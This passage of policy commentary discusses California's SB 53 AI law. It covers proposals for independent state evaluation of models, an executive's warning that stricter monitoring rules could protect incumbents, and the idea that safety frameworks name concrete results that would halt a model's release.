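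Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to have a stronger system for evaluating models, which would let officials check companies' claims without relying on the companies' own evidence. This would not be enough by itself, because officials who found that a model was dangerous could not use SB 53 unless they also found a broken promise, a misleading statement or a missing document.

Stricter requirements would also have drawbacks. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, warned Quiroz-Gutierrez that stronger rules on monitoring during development could create a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller ones. This concern is serious for expensive monitoring systems but much less so for frameworks, because only large developers have to publish one and stating a decision rule takes very little work.

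California could require each framework to name, for every capability threshold, at least one observable result that would stop a release. Companies would still choose the result, and some would choose one that is very unlikely to occur. But critics could challenge that choice before the release, and the Attorney General would have a specific promise to enforce if the company got that result and released the model anyway.
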